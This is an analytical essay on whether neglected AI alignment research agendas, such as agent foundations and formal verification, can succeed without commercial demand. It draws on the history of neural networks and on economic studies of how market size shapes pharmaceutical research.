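# Missing commercial demand and the rescue of neglected alignment research

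## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple units. For decades only a small group of researchers worked on such programs. Then large companies wanted them for recognising speech and images, and today nearly every prominent AI system is a neural network. Some lines of AI safety research are now about as marginal as neural networks once were, and a few may turn out to be just as right. But companies took up neural networks to improve their products, and no company has a similar need for what these safety researchers might produce. If commercial demand is what rescued neural networks, their history gives little reason to expect the same for safety research that lacks such demand.

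### Alignment and its research agendas

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes the problem as how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Developers already have methods that work acceptably on current systems. In the best-known method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. But people cannot rate answers well when they do not understand them, and more capable systems will produce more such answers. The Institute judges that today's methods are probably insufficient for future systems.

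A research agenda is a line of research with its own central questions, methods and community. Alignment has dozens, and they vary greatly in size. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on nudging models toward better outputs, most of them in AI companies' training teams. Published papers are just as unevenly distributed. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 under better use of human feedback and two under "safety by design", a category that includes both agendas discussed below. Companies keep some research private, so the count is only a partial guide to what they do.

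### Neglected is not the same as unpromising

A neglected agenda is one that few people work on and that gets little funding, whether or not it deserves more. Few physicists work on perpetual motion machines, for example, and rightly so. Neural networks are the standard example of undeserved neglect. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. Most of the necessary algorithms existed for decades before the wider field accepted deep neural networks as a promising direction.

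The example shows that a neglected idea can be right. It doesn't show how often that happens, because people write histories of the ideas that succeeded, so a funder cannot decide where to put money by counting papers or staff. Delaney and colleagues deliberately did not assess how promising each approach is, and said that research success is hard to predict.

### Two neglected agendas

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, meant to support the alignment of very capable AI. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own program. The problem of tiling agents is how the system or its designers could be sure that the rewritten version will keep the original goals. Simulating the new version beforehand may not be enough, because it may reason better than the original. A solution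 would consist of definitions and theorems, which someone would still have to turn into software.

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Writing the specification and checking the system against it are separate jobs, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists them separately. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a robot moving among people will never hit one of them, or that the chance of a collision stays below a stated figure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such guarantees from a mathematical model of the robot's surroundings, a specification, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can audit. Engineers already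 write specifications for collisions, but it is much harder to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

### Push funding and pull funding

Someone who has lost a dog can pay a neighbour by the hour to look for it, or offer a reward for its return. The hourly wage is push funding, which pays for the attempt whether or not the dog is found. The reward is pull funding, which the owner pays only to whoever brings the dog back, even a stranger. In research, push funding is usually a grant, and the best-known form of pull funding is a prize.

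The economist Christopher Snyder, who helped design a large pull programme for vaccines, points out in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that the most familiar pull is the ordinary commercial market. Whoever develops an electric-car battery with a much longer range needs no prize, because there will be a huge market for it. Commercial pull is the effect that prospective buyers have on research. Nobody has to design it or budget for it, and it gets stronger the more useful the result is.

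Deliberate pull funding requires the payer to define the goal precisely. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) note that a request for work on pandemic preparedness may be enough for a grant, but a reward needs something closer to a vaccine at least 75% effective against two named groups of coronaviruses. Otherwise the payer and researcher will quarrel over whether anyone has earned the money. Customers in a market avoid much of this burden because they can try a product and decide whether they like it.

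Their example of American biofuels shows that demand also has limits. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of ethanol. Producers of corn ethanol had a mature process and met their targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and its producers fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly lowered the required volumes. Guaranteed buyers brought the mature technology to market quickly but did far less for the one that still needed research. So even people who expect commercial demand to drive progress must accept that someone has to fund the early research.

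### Short timelines

Short timelines is the view that AI able to do most intellectual work, or to escape human control, will arrive within a few years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a version of this view. He now expects artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

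Many informed people expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for when more than half the panel will agree that general intelligence exists, though agreement may come later than the event itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. This somewhat favours the earlier dates, but 18 months is too short a period to settle a dispute about decades.

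The dispute matters for neglected agendas because basic research is slow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years a leading proponent of agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues report that it moved away from the work because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. That is a judgement about speed, and it doesn't imply that the agenda was wrong.

### Keeping an agenda alive, and rescuing it

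A research agenda stays alive as long as some people have the means to continue it and train successors. Otherwise, its questions and methods can be lost. Hooker recounts that nobody continued Charles Babbage's work on a general-purpose computer after he died in 1871, and engineers had to rediscover ideas such as conditional branching about a century later. An agenda can stay alive for decades without being rescued. Rescue means that it gets enough people, money and equipment for its methods to be fully tested and, where they work, used in the systems that firms build.

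With this distinction the argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Grants kept neural networks alive, but commercial demand made them succeed.
2. Some neglected alignment agendas may be right, as neural networks were.
3. No firm has a comparable reason to pay for their results.
4. Nothing else will supply what firms supplied, soon enough.

The conclusion is that keeping these agendas alive will not be enough to rescue them.

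The first premise is a historical claim about causes, so it needs more support than the fact that firms arrived at about the time neural networks began to outperform other methods. Hooker offers a rival explanation, blaming the long delay largely on unsuitable chips and crediting its end to graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. Earlier attempts to make special chips for neural networks had died out for lack of a consumer market. If Hooker is right, commerce still rescued neural networks, but partly by accident, through customers who bought graphics processors for other uses.

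The premise that some neglected agendas may be right is a very modest forecast about how research will turn out. A funder who gives agent foundations a one in twenty chance of being right can accept it. The conclusion does not strictly depend on this premise, since a mistaken agenda without buyers will not be rescued either. The argument includes it because otherwise nobody would have a reason to mind that these agendas are not rescued.

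Companies underinvest in most kinds of research because they capture only part of the value it creates, so the economic claim about firms has to be that the gap is unusually wide in these cases. Delaney and colleagues looked for three sorts of corporate incentive (reputation, regulation and usefulness) and found little of any for safety by design. The public takes little notice of speculative long-term bets, regulators can hardly order a firm to do basic research, and the results seem unlikely to improve products while existing techniques keep working. By contrast, companies had a second reason to develop training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million alignment fund, which Anthropic and Microsoft also back, but such donations are not the same as demand, because a donor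 funds an attempt and doesn't need to use the results.

The last premise combines an economic claim with a forecast. The economic claim is that free tools from commercial AI, larger grants, prizes, purchase commitments and legal mandates cannot do what paying customers did. The forecast is that none of them will do it in time, which depends heavily on the timeline. A programme that needs fifteen years would finish too late to be useful if Hassabis is right, but comfortably early if the arrival date is 2050. A funder with enough money could also make this premise false by acting on it, but could not change the history.

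The argument relies on an unstated analogy between the history of one field, neural networks, and other fields. Neural networks needed fast chips and large datasets before anyone could see how good they were, whereas a theorem about self-modifying programs may need only a dozen able mathematicians and some years of uninterrupted work. If so, completing such an agenda might not cost much more than keeping it alive, although someone would still have to put the theorem to use.

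### What a funder should do with it

If the whole argument holds, a funder who pays a few researchers to carry on buys continuity and very little else. That can be worth funding in case very capable AI takes a long time to arrive, because others could later expand the agenda without having to reconstruct it. A funder who expects very capable AI before 2030 has less reason to pay for continuity, and would do better to fund alignment research that companies already have some reason to adopt, or efforts to slow AI development. A prize would not be the obvious choice, since part of the argument is that such substitutes for commercial demand will fail or come too late.

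If the argument fails, the right response depends on which part is wrong. If patient grants carried neural networks to success, more patient grants are a reasonable plan for alignment too. If cheap chips from another industry were responsible, a funder should look for commercial tools that a neglected agenda could borrow and pay researchers to adapt them. Evidence that firms do want the results, perhaps for a narrow use such as checking software, would favour paying for the early work and leaving the rest to customers. If a prize or a mandate could work in time, the funder should put money into it soon, because such schemes take years to set up. And if the agendas are simply wrong, the funder can drop them, though that seems hard to establish without first giving them something like a full trial.

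## What industry did for neural networks

The first premise is that grants kept neural networks alive and commercial demand made them succeed. The order of events supports the claim about grants fairly well, but the claim about demand needs qualifying. Companies had wanted speech recognition since the 1970s, and for more than thirty years they paid for a different method. They put neural networks into phones within a few years of seeing them work on speech, and corporate money then made the field enormous.

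### The marginal years

Neural networks had some prestige at first. In the late 1950s the American military funded the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognise simple images by adjusting 512 weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a machine with one layer of weights could recognise only a very limited range of patterns. By the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped the subject, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI research in Communications of the ACM. Psychologists and engineers kept working on it outside the leading AI departments. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, drew attention to backpropagation as a way to train networks with several layers, which do not have the limits that Minsky and Papert had found. Interest rose again in the mid-1990s, but the field stayed marginal until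 the 2010s.

Fashion explains some of this neglect, but the networks of the time also performed unimpressively, and a company that ignored them in 1995 was acting reasonably on the evidence it had. Around 1990 researchers tried neural networks on speech, using a single hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output). Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, recall that the gains were too small to challenge the method already in use. Neither the computers nor the training procedures could handle many layers and a lot of data. Work on images was limited too, because deep networks (those with many layers) clearly beat simpler methods only when they have plenty of examples, and most datasets of the 1990s were tiny. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, mentions a widely used collection in which many datasets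 held only hundreds or a few thousand low-resolution images.

Universities and public funders paid for most of the work in these years. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. In 1987 he became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-term research, largely with public money. CIFAR and Canada's natural sciences research council supported his work (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Yann LeCun also joined, and he, Hinton and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had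 28 participants.

Press accounts put the programme's cost at about 10 million dollars over ten years. Sandusky gives no budget, but CIFAR's overall spending makes the press figure plausible. The Canadian industry ministry's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* puts the institute's whole core budget at about 21 million dollars a year in the late 2010s. CIFAR then ran about 14 programmes, so each could have had at most 1.5 million a year on average. The much larger sums linked to CIFAR paid for other things. According to an earlier evaluation (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2017), the ministry gave CIFAR 119 million dollars over thirty years for all its programmes, which ranged from cosmology to child development. The government's 125 million dollars for a national AI strategy came in 2017, after neural networks had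 succeeded.

CIFAR could do a lot with a million dollars a year because it did not pay salaries. It gave researchers fairly small sums on top of their university pay, and brought each programme's members together two or three times a year. CIFAR reports that Hinton later called the programme "crucial" because it put good people in contact. The full cost of keeping the field alive was therefore well above 10 million dollars, most of it ordinary academic salaries.

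It is harder to establish whether the field would have died without this money. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) maintains that Bengio's group in Montreal could not have continued without government funding, and stresses that CIFAR did not tie its grants to commercial aims. The 2017 evaluation is more cautious about CIFAR's achievements in general, because most of the projects it supports have other funders and the evaluators found it difficult to credit results to CIFAR in particular. Which public body deserves the credit makes little difference to the premise. Long-term funding with no commercial purpose supported much of the work through the lean years, and the sums were modest.

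### A small market for reading digits

Neural networks had some paying customers while the field was marginal. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, worked on networks that could read handwritten digits. The US Postal Service wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes and supplied the training data. LeCun, who worked at Bell Labs, developed the convolutional network for such problems. It processes a small patch of the image, perhaps 10 by 10 pixels, then moves along and applies the same weights to the next patch. According to *Deep Learning Comes of Age* in Communications of the ACM, this greatly reduced the number of connections, which let such networks succeed on the weak computers of the time.

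Bell Labs even worked on special chips for neural networks. In 1996, after successful field trials, the manufacturer NCR built the digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines. Despite a useful product and the support of a rich company, the field stayed marginal for well over a decade.

One likely reason is that the market was too narrow. A bank whose machines already read digits well has little reason to pay for a network that recognises other things. Larger problems also needed computers and datasets that did not exist yet, so more customers might not have helped much. Either way, commercial demand rescued digit reading but not the field as a whole. The division of labour between companies and public funders was also less clear than the premise suggests, because a company's research laboratory employed LeCun and Bengio for part of the period when neural networks were marginal,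 and public grants supported them too.

### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

The breakthrough in industry came through speech recognition, and it depended on how engineers had built speech recognisers. A typical system first cut the recording into frames, each a small fraction of a second long. An acoustic model scored how well each frame fitted each of several thousand states, which are roughly the beginning, middle and end of a speech sound, with separate versions for different neighbouring sounds. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how one state follows another, allowed for differences in speaking speed. A language model scored which sequences of words were likely. A search program called the decoder combined these scores and picked the best sentence.

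For decades, nearly everyone in speech recognition used Gaussian mixtures as the acoustic model. A Gaussian mixture describes the sounds that belong to a state as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Hinton and his collaborators replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network and kept almost everything else the same.

The swap required one small calculation. A network that classifies frames gives $p(s \mid x)$, the probability of state $s$ given the sound $x$. The decoder needs the reverse, $p(x \mid s)$, which is how probable the sound is given the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

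$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(s)}$$

$p(x)$ is the same for every state, so it cannot change which sentence scores best, and the engineers could ignore it. They could get $p(s)$ by counting how often each state occurs in the training data. Dividing the network's outputs by these frequencies gave scores that the old decoder could use. The old system also supplied the training labels by matching each frame of transcribed speech to a state.

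This made the network easy to try. A company could retrain one component, run its usual test and see whether the number of errors fell. If the network had also required a new decoder and language model, a product team would have needed much stronger evidence before starting.

The early evidence was not strong. In 2009 the Toronto group presented results on TIMIT, a small public benchmark on which systems identify individual speech sounds. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the network as only slightly better than the best single system then in the literature. A later comparison on the 192 test sentences gives error rates of 22.4% for a six-layer network and 24.8% for that rival. But at about the same time as the Toronto work, other researchers got a carefully tuned Gaussian system down to 21.7%. Microsoft's researchers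 had a further reason to continue, because they found that the network made very different mistakes from the rival system and was evidently picking up something the rival missed.

The same year, Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. Larger trials followed at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and Hinton and colleagues summarize the results.

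| Task | Hours of training speech for the network | Errors with Gaussian mixtures | Errors with a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard telephone calls (words) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news (words) | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube (words) | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input (words) | 5,870 | 16.0%, with far more training speech | 12.3% |

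The Bing recordings came from people searching by mobile phone, often with noise or music in the background. The share of sentences the system got entirely right rose from 63.8% to 69.6%. Microsoft's researchers then applied the same method to Switchboard, a public collection of recorded telephone conversations, and errors fell by a third. A Gaussian system needed 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording to match the new result (18.6%). John Platt, who managed machine learning groups at Microsoft Research, said that error rates in speech recognition had been stuck for more than a decade, and that a clever new idea usually reduced them by 2% to 5%.

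The people reporting these results had developed the method, which is a reason for some caution. But they compared it with highly tuned systems, some of which their own companies relied on, and anyone could check the Switchboard result against public data. The gains were also uneven, with an improvement of only 1.3 percentage points on broadcast news. The Google comparison probably overstates the network's advantage a little, since Google's older and more heavily trained system had supplied the network's training labels.

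One of the Switchboard comparisons helps explain why earlier attempts had failed. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer and another with seven, each with about 45 million weights. Before further refinements, the shallow network got 25.7% of words wrong and the deep one 19.6%. In 1990, researchers could effectively train only the shallow kind.

Companies quickly put these results to use. At first a recogniser with a deep network needed 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, too slow to keep up with the speaker. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds without losing accuracy by storing the weights less precisely and using fast instructions on ordinary processors. Google put a deep network into version 4.1 of its Android phone software, and Microsoft used one for voice search.

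### AlexNet and the companies' response

Companies were much less involved in image recognition before its breakthrough. In 2009 academic researchers released ImageNet, an image collection they used to create a contest with about a million training images in 1,000 categories. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), a previous standard contest had about 20,000 images in 20 categories. The winners of the 2010 ImageNet contest used support vector machines, then a standard statistical method for classification.

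In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. They trained it for a week on two graphics processors from the chip maker Nvidia. The contest counted a program as wrong on an image if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong on about 16% of images and its closest competitor on 26%. In later contests most teams used deep learning, the usual name for work with many-layered networks.

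AlexNet was a university project. The team needed two graphics cards, a public dataset and several years of accumulated ideas, but no customer. This is the best evidence that neural networks would have beaten other methods on a respected image test even without commercial demand.

Companies responded by hiring the researchers. According to the University of Toronto, Google gave Hinton's research group $600,000 and soon afterwards bought the company he had formed with his students. Hinton worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023. Other early members of the CIFAR programme eventually took senior posts in industry. Sandusky lists Sebastian Seung as head of research at Samsung, Max Welling as a vice president at Qualcomm, and Ruslan Salakhutdinov as a former director of AI research at Apple. Companies could hire these researchers because public money had supported them and their students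 when few companies were interested.

### What companies supplied and what they got from elsewhere

In speech, the companies' most important contribution was probably labelled data. In Microsoft's experiments on Bing, doubling the labelled training speech from 24 to 48 hours raised sentence accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%, while adding a moderate amount of unlabelled speech instead raised it only to 69.8%. Google had thousands of hours of recorded queries and an existing recogniser good enough to label them. A university group would have found it very hard to assemble anything similar.

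Labelled data also turned out to matter more than pre-training, the idea that had revived the field. In 2006 Hinton introduced this method, which trains a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled examples before the main training begins. It persuaded many researchers that deep networks were practical again. But on Switchboard it reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point, and Deng and colleagues report that it is unnecessary when labelled data are very plentiful. Researchers could get much the same benefit by choosing the starting weights carefully.

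Companies also supplied engineers and computers on a scale that universities could not afford. Researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. Google's engineers wrote software that split the training of one network across a large cluster of machines. Only companies could deliver the results to millions of users, whose recordings could then become more training data.

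Other ingredients came from outside the field, and the most valuable was the graphics processor. It performs many simple calculations at once, which both drawing a game scene and training a neural network require. Hinton and colleagues estimated that using one made training ten to a hundred times faster. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) observes that this match was a coincidence. It gave neural networks a spillover, a benefit that one activity provides to another without being paid for it. Researchers had to buy the cards, but gamers had paid for most of the development.

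All this could support Hooker's explanation of the long delay, which stresses unsuitable chips. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) likewise names graphics processors and other hardware improvements as the main factors in the revival of convolutional networks. But the survey cites work from as early as 2004 on running neural networks on graphics processors, and support vector machines still won the ImageNet contest in 2010. Suitable hardware was necessary, but the field also needed large labelled datasets and people who had learned to train deep networks on them.

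Datasets and benchmarks came partly from academic and public sources. Before ImageNet became the main test, many researchers developed their methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny labelled pictures named after the Canadian institute. In *Impact of the CIFAR Datasets on the development of deep learning*, Aldo Geuna reports that CIFAR-10 received more than twice as many citations on average as other datasets. The Switchboard experiments used a test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Public tests of this kind helped an unfashionable method because everyone faced the same data and scoring, so even sceptics of the theory behind AlexNet could not easily dismiss its lead of ten percentage points.

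The premise therefore needs rewording. Commercial demand did not fund most of the research that made neural networks competitive, and the demand that funded the chips was for better games. Once the networks began to outperform other methods, or in speech recognition came close enough to look promising, companies spent heavily on improving them and quickly put them into products. Without that spending, neural networks would probably still have become a respected academic method, but they would have grown much more slowly and stayed much smaller.

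### Thirty years of demand for a rival method

Speech recognition is a harder case for the premise, because the customers were there long before the rescue. IBM took up the subject in the 1970s, when smaller, cheaper computers were threatening its mainframe business. Speech recognition needed so much computing power that it looked like a new reason to buy a mainframe. The group's director, Fred Jelinek, gave up encoding the rules of language by hand and built statistical models that learned from examples, which he said worked better than relying on linguists.

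The group needed a lot of text at a time when little was available in electronic form. Its largest source was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking was transcribing continuous speech on home computers, and in 2011 Apple brought the same basic approach to the iPhone with Siri.

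For more than thirty years there was strong commercial demand for speech recognition, one of the things neural networks would eventually do best. Companies spent their money on hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures because those methods worked better at the time. But the spending also made those methods harder to beat. Hinton and colleagues say that Gaussian mixtures had been refined by a huge amount of research and were so successful that it was difficult for any new method to outperform them. Commercial demand may well have prolonged the neglect of neural networks in speech recognition, because it gave able researchers a good reason to work on something else.

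The same spending later provided much of what deep networks needed. By the time the networks were ready, companies had collected the recordings, written the decoders and built the systems that labelled the training data. The companies also knew exactly how much a lower error rate was worth to them.

Buyers mostly do not care which method produces the result they want. An agenda can therefore have eager potential customers and still wait decades if another method serves them better in the meantime. In speech recognition, a strong incumbent method held neural networks back, and the lack of a buyer was never the main difficulty. For a neglected alignment agenda, the lack of a buyer and competition from an established method are separate obstacles, and finding a buyer would remove only the first.

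### A success chosen after the fact

People compare alignment research with neural networks because neural networks succeeded. A fair test of whether demand rescues neglected research would instead list the fields that were marginal at some past date, note which ones had buyers, and check what happened to each.

The history in Communications of the ACM contains a few cases that would belong on such a list, and they do not fit a simple rule. Expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, attracted many startups and a lot of public money in the 1980s. The market then collapsed, and although companies kept using similar rules under other names, the approach lost its leading place in AI. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, argued that robots should react directly to their surroundings, as insects do, without first building a model of the world. A company he founded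 with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s, but his approach did not take over the field. Artificial life, the study of simulated organisms that reproduce and evolve inside a computer, caused excitement in the early 1990s and then faded. A large buyer might have rescued it or only wasted money on it.

Neural networks are a single success, but they show that a field can survive on small grants for a long time and still be able to expand when conditions change. The history of speech recognition also shows that companies that badly want a result may not soon find the best way to get it.

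The history of neural networks alone cannot show whether commercial demand was necessary for the field's recovery, because that would require looking at other neglected fields that recovered without buyers. Comparing periods within this history helps a little. In 1996 the field had a paying customer for its digit reader but stayed marginal. After 2012 several of the world's richest companies wanted its results, and it grew very quickly. But between those dates graphics processors became fast, ImageNet appeared and researchers learned to train deep networks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra customers.

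## What commercial pull consists of

Economists have better evidence from medicine about how customers affect research, because the market for a treatment sometimes grows for reasons unrelated to the science. To apply that evidence to alignment, we need a definition of commercial pull precise enough to check against a particular research agenda.

### Five conditions

Commercial pull comes from buyers who will pay for research because its results improve something they sell or use. It is strong when five conditions hold:

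1. There is a buyer with a budget, meaning a firm or public body that would be better off with the result and has money to spend on it.
2. There is a measure that ranks rival methods, so that the buyer can see which works better without understanding the theory behind either.
3. The result has a place in an existing product, where engineers can put it without rebuilding everything around it.
4. The return comes soon enough to matter to the people who decide on the spending.
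5. Whoever pays for the research can keep enough of the gain to cover the cost, and doesn't lose most of it to imitators or to people who pay nothing.

In speech recognition all five held for many years, and for most of that time the money went to a rival of neural networks.

Companies also pay for research for other reasons. One way to tell the motives apart is by what would make each person stop. Donors stop when they lose faith in the project. Researchers who want prestige leave a topic when their colleagues stop admiring it, and curious ones leave when they have the answer or get bored. A commercial buyer stops when a cheaper method gives the same improvement. If the head of an AI company funds agent foundations out of fear of a catastrophe, the money may be very useful, but it depends on one person's opinions, which the next head may not share.

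### Larger markets and new drugs

Better drugs attract more customers, so a link between large markets and many new drugs could run in either direction. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population, which no drug company's success caused. As the baby boom generation moved from youth into middle age, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take.

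Their model of the industry gives a short equation for the rate $n$ at which new drugs of one type appear:

$$n = \max(\delta\pi - r,\ 0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the yearly profit from owning the best drug of that type, which rises in proportion to the size of the market, $\delta$ is the rate of successful innovation per dollar of research, and $r$ is the interest rate. Because $\delta$ and $\pi$ are multiplied together, a large market can make up for difficult science, but if $\delta\pi$ is below $r$, nobody does the research.

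Acemoglu and Linn sorted the drugs that American regulators approved between 1970 and 2000 into 33 categories. To estimate each category's potential market, they used surveys from the late 1990s to fix each age group's spending pattern, and let only the groups' total income change. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, about 4% more non-generic drugs appeared in it, and 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. These effects seem so large because actual markets also grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to the actual market.

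A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, found that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new drugs. It measured market size by what patients, insurers and governments would spend on a disease during a patent's lifetime. If that ratio held throughout, doubling a market would increase the number of new drugs by only about a fifth. Both studies find that demand matters, but the later estimate is about a quarter of the earlier one.

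Acemoglu and Linn conclude that pharmaceutical research responds to changes in market size 10 to 20 years before they happen. Companies can plan that far ahead because the number of 60-year-olds in 2040 is easy to predict. Few buyers could forecast their need for a particular kind of AI safety research nearly as well.

### How far back the effect reaches

A larger market for approved drugs may do little for early research. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, examined three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. A fund announced in 1986 protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Officials wanted more people to receive existing vaccines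 and were not trying to encourage research. Finkelstein compared these vaccines with vaccines against 26 other diseases.

The policies added about 1.2 new clinical trials a year for each affected disease, compared with about 0.5 a year before. The extra trials cost roughly $20 million a year per disease, or 6 cents for each additional dollar of expected yearly sales. Regulators also approved more new vaccines for these diseases, but only once a policy had been in force for at least seven years.

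Finkelstein detected no such effect at earlier stages, in either animal tests or patent filings, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years. The data on these stages are poorer, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the speed of the increase in clinical trials suggests that companies were using research they had already done. Trials increased after about a year, and for the first three years nearly all the increase came from companies that already sold vaccines. Such companies routinely shelve candidates after animal tests if they do not expect to make money from them, and higher demand gave them a reason to resume work on some of them.

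*Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) studied the introduction of Medicare prescription drug coverage and found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research over the following decade. Where customers are poor, a company may not resume work on even a shelved drug or vaccine without a grant. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* describes a malaria vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline left untested for 15 years, apparently until push funding paid for trials.

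Agent foundations resembles the stage before animal tests, because its researchers are still looking for the right definitions. On this evidence, a new customer for its results would probably do little to advance the research within a decade.

### Slow results

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies research that patients badly want but companies neglect because the results take too long. Its opening example is lung cancer, for which American regulators had approved eight new drugs in five years, all for patients with the most advanced form.

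A company usually has to show that a cancer drug lengthens lives. That can be quick when the patients are very ill, but in early-stage cancer the difference may take ten years or more to appear. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that the patent usually starts running soon after the laboratory work, so a long trial leaves the company fewer years to sell the drug without competition.

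Companies run fewer trials for cancers that patients survive longer, but that alone proves little, because early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs. Williams (2019) points out in *What inventions are we missing?* that a planner who cared only about the public good would also favour projects that finish sooner.

The researchers therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, regulators routinely accept white blood cell count as a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts survival, so a trial can finish quickly even if the patients live for decades. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. Each year cut from the delay before a drug reached the market raised research investment by 7% to 23%.

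Public funders avoid long projects too, though less strongly. According to The Journalist's Resource, publicly financed trials fall by 8.6% for each ten-point rise in a cancer's five-year survival rate, and privately financed trials fall by a further 4.4%. The researchers estimate that people diagnosed in 2003 alone lost a total of 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, according to Drug Discovery News.

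Companies held back from investing in drugs for early-stage cancer, despite willing buyers, because they could not show quickly that a drug worked. Where regulators accepted a faster measure, much more investment followed. For some neglected research, a trusted early test may help more than another customer would.

### Demand and radical invention

By the late 1970s several well-known studies had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed them and found many of the conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences that had little to do with a market. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists other faults, including that the studies left out basic research and often measured how an invention spread instead of examining where it came from.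 Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but not that it is sufficient.

Acemoglu and Linn avoid the vagueness by measuring a market in money and giving the difficulty of the science a separate term in their equation. But they too count finished products. A better test of Mowery and Rosenberg's view is a case where demand rose sharply and someone recorded the important inventions.

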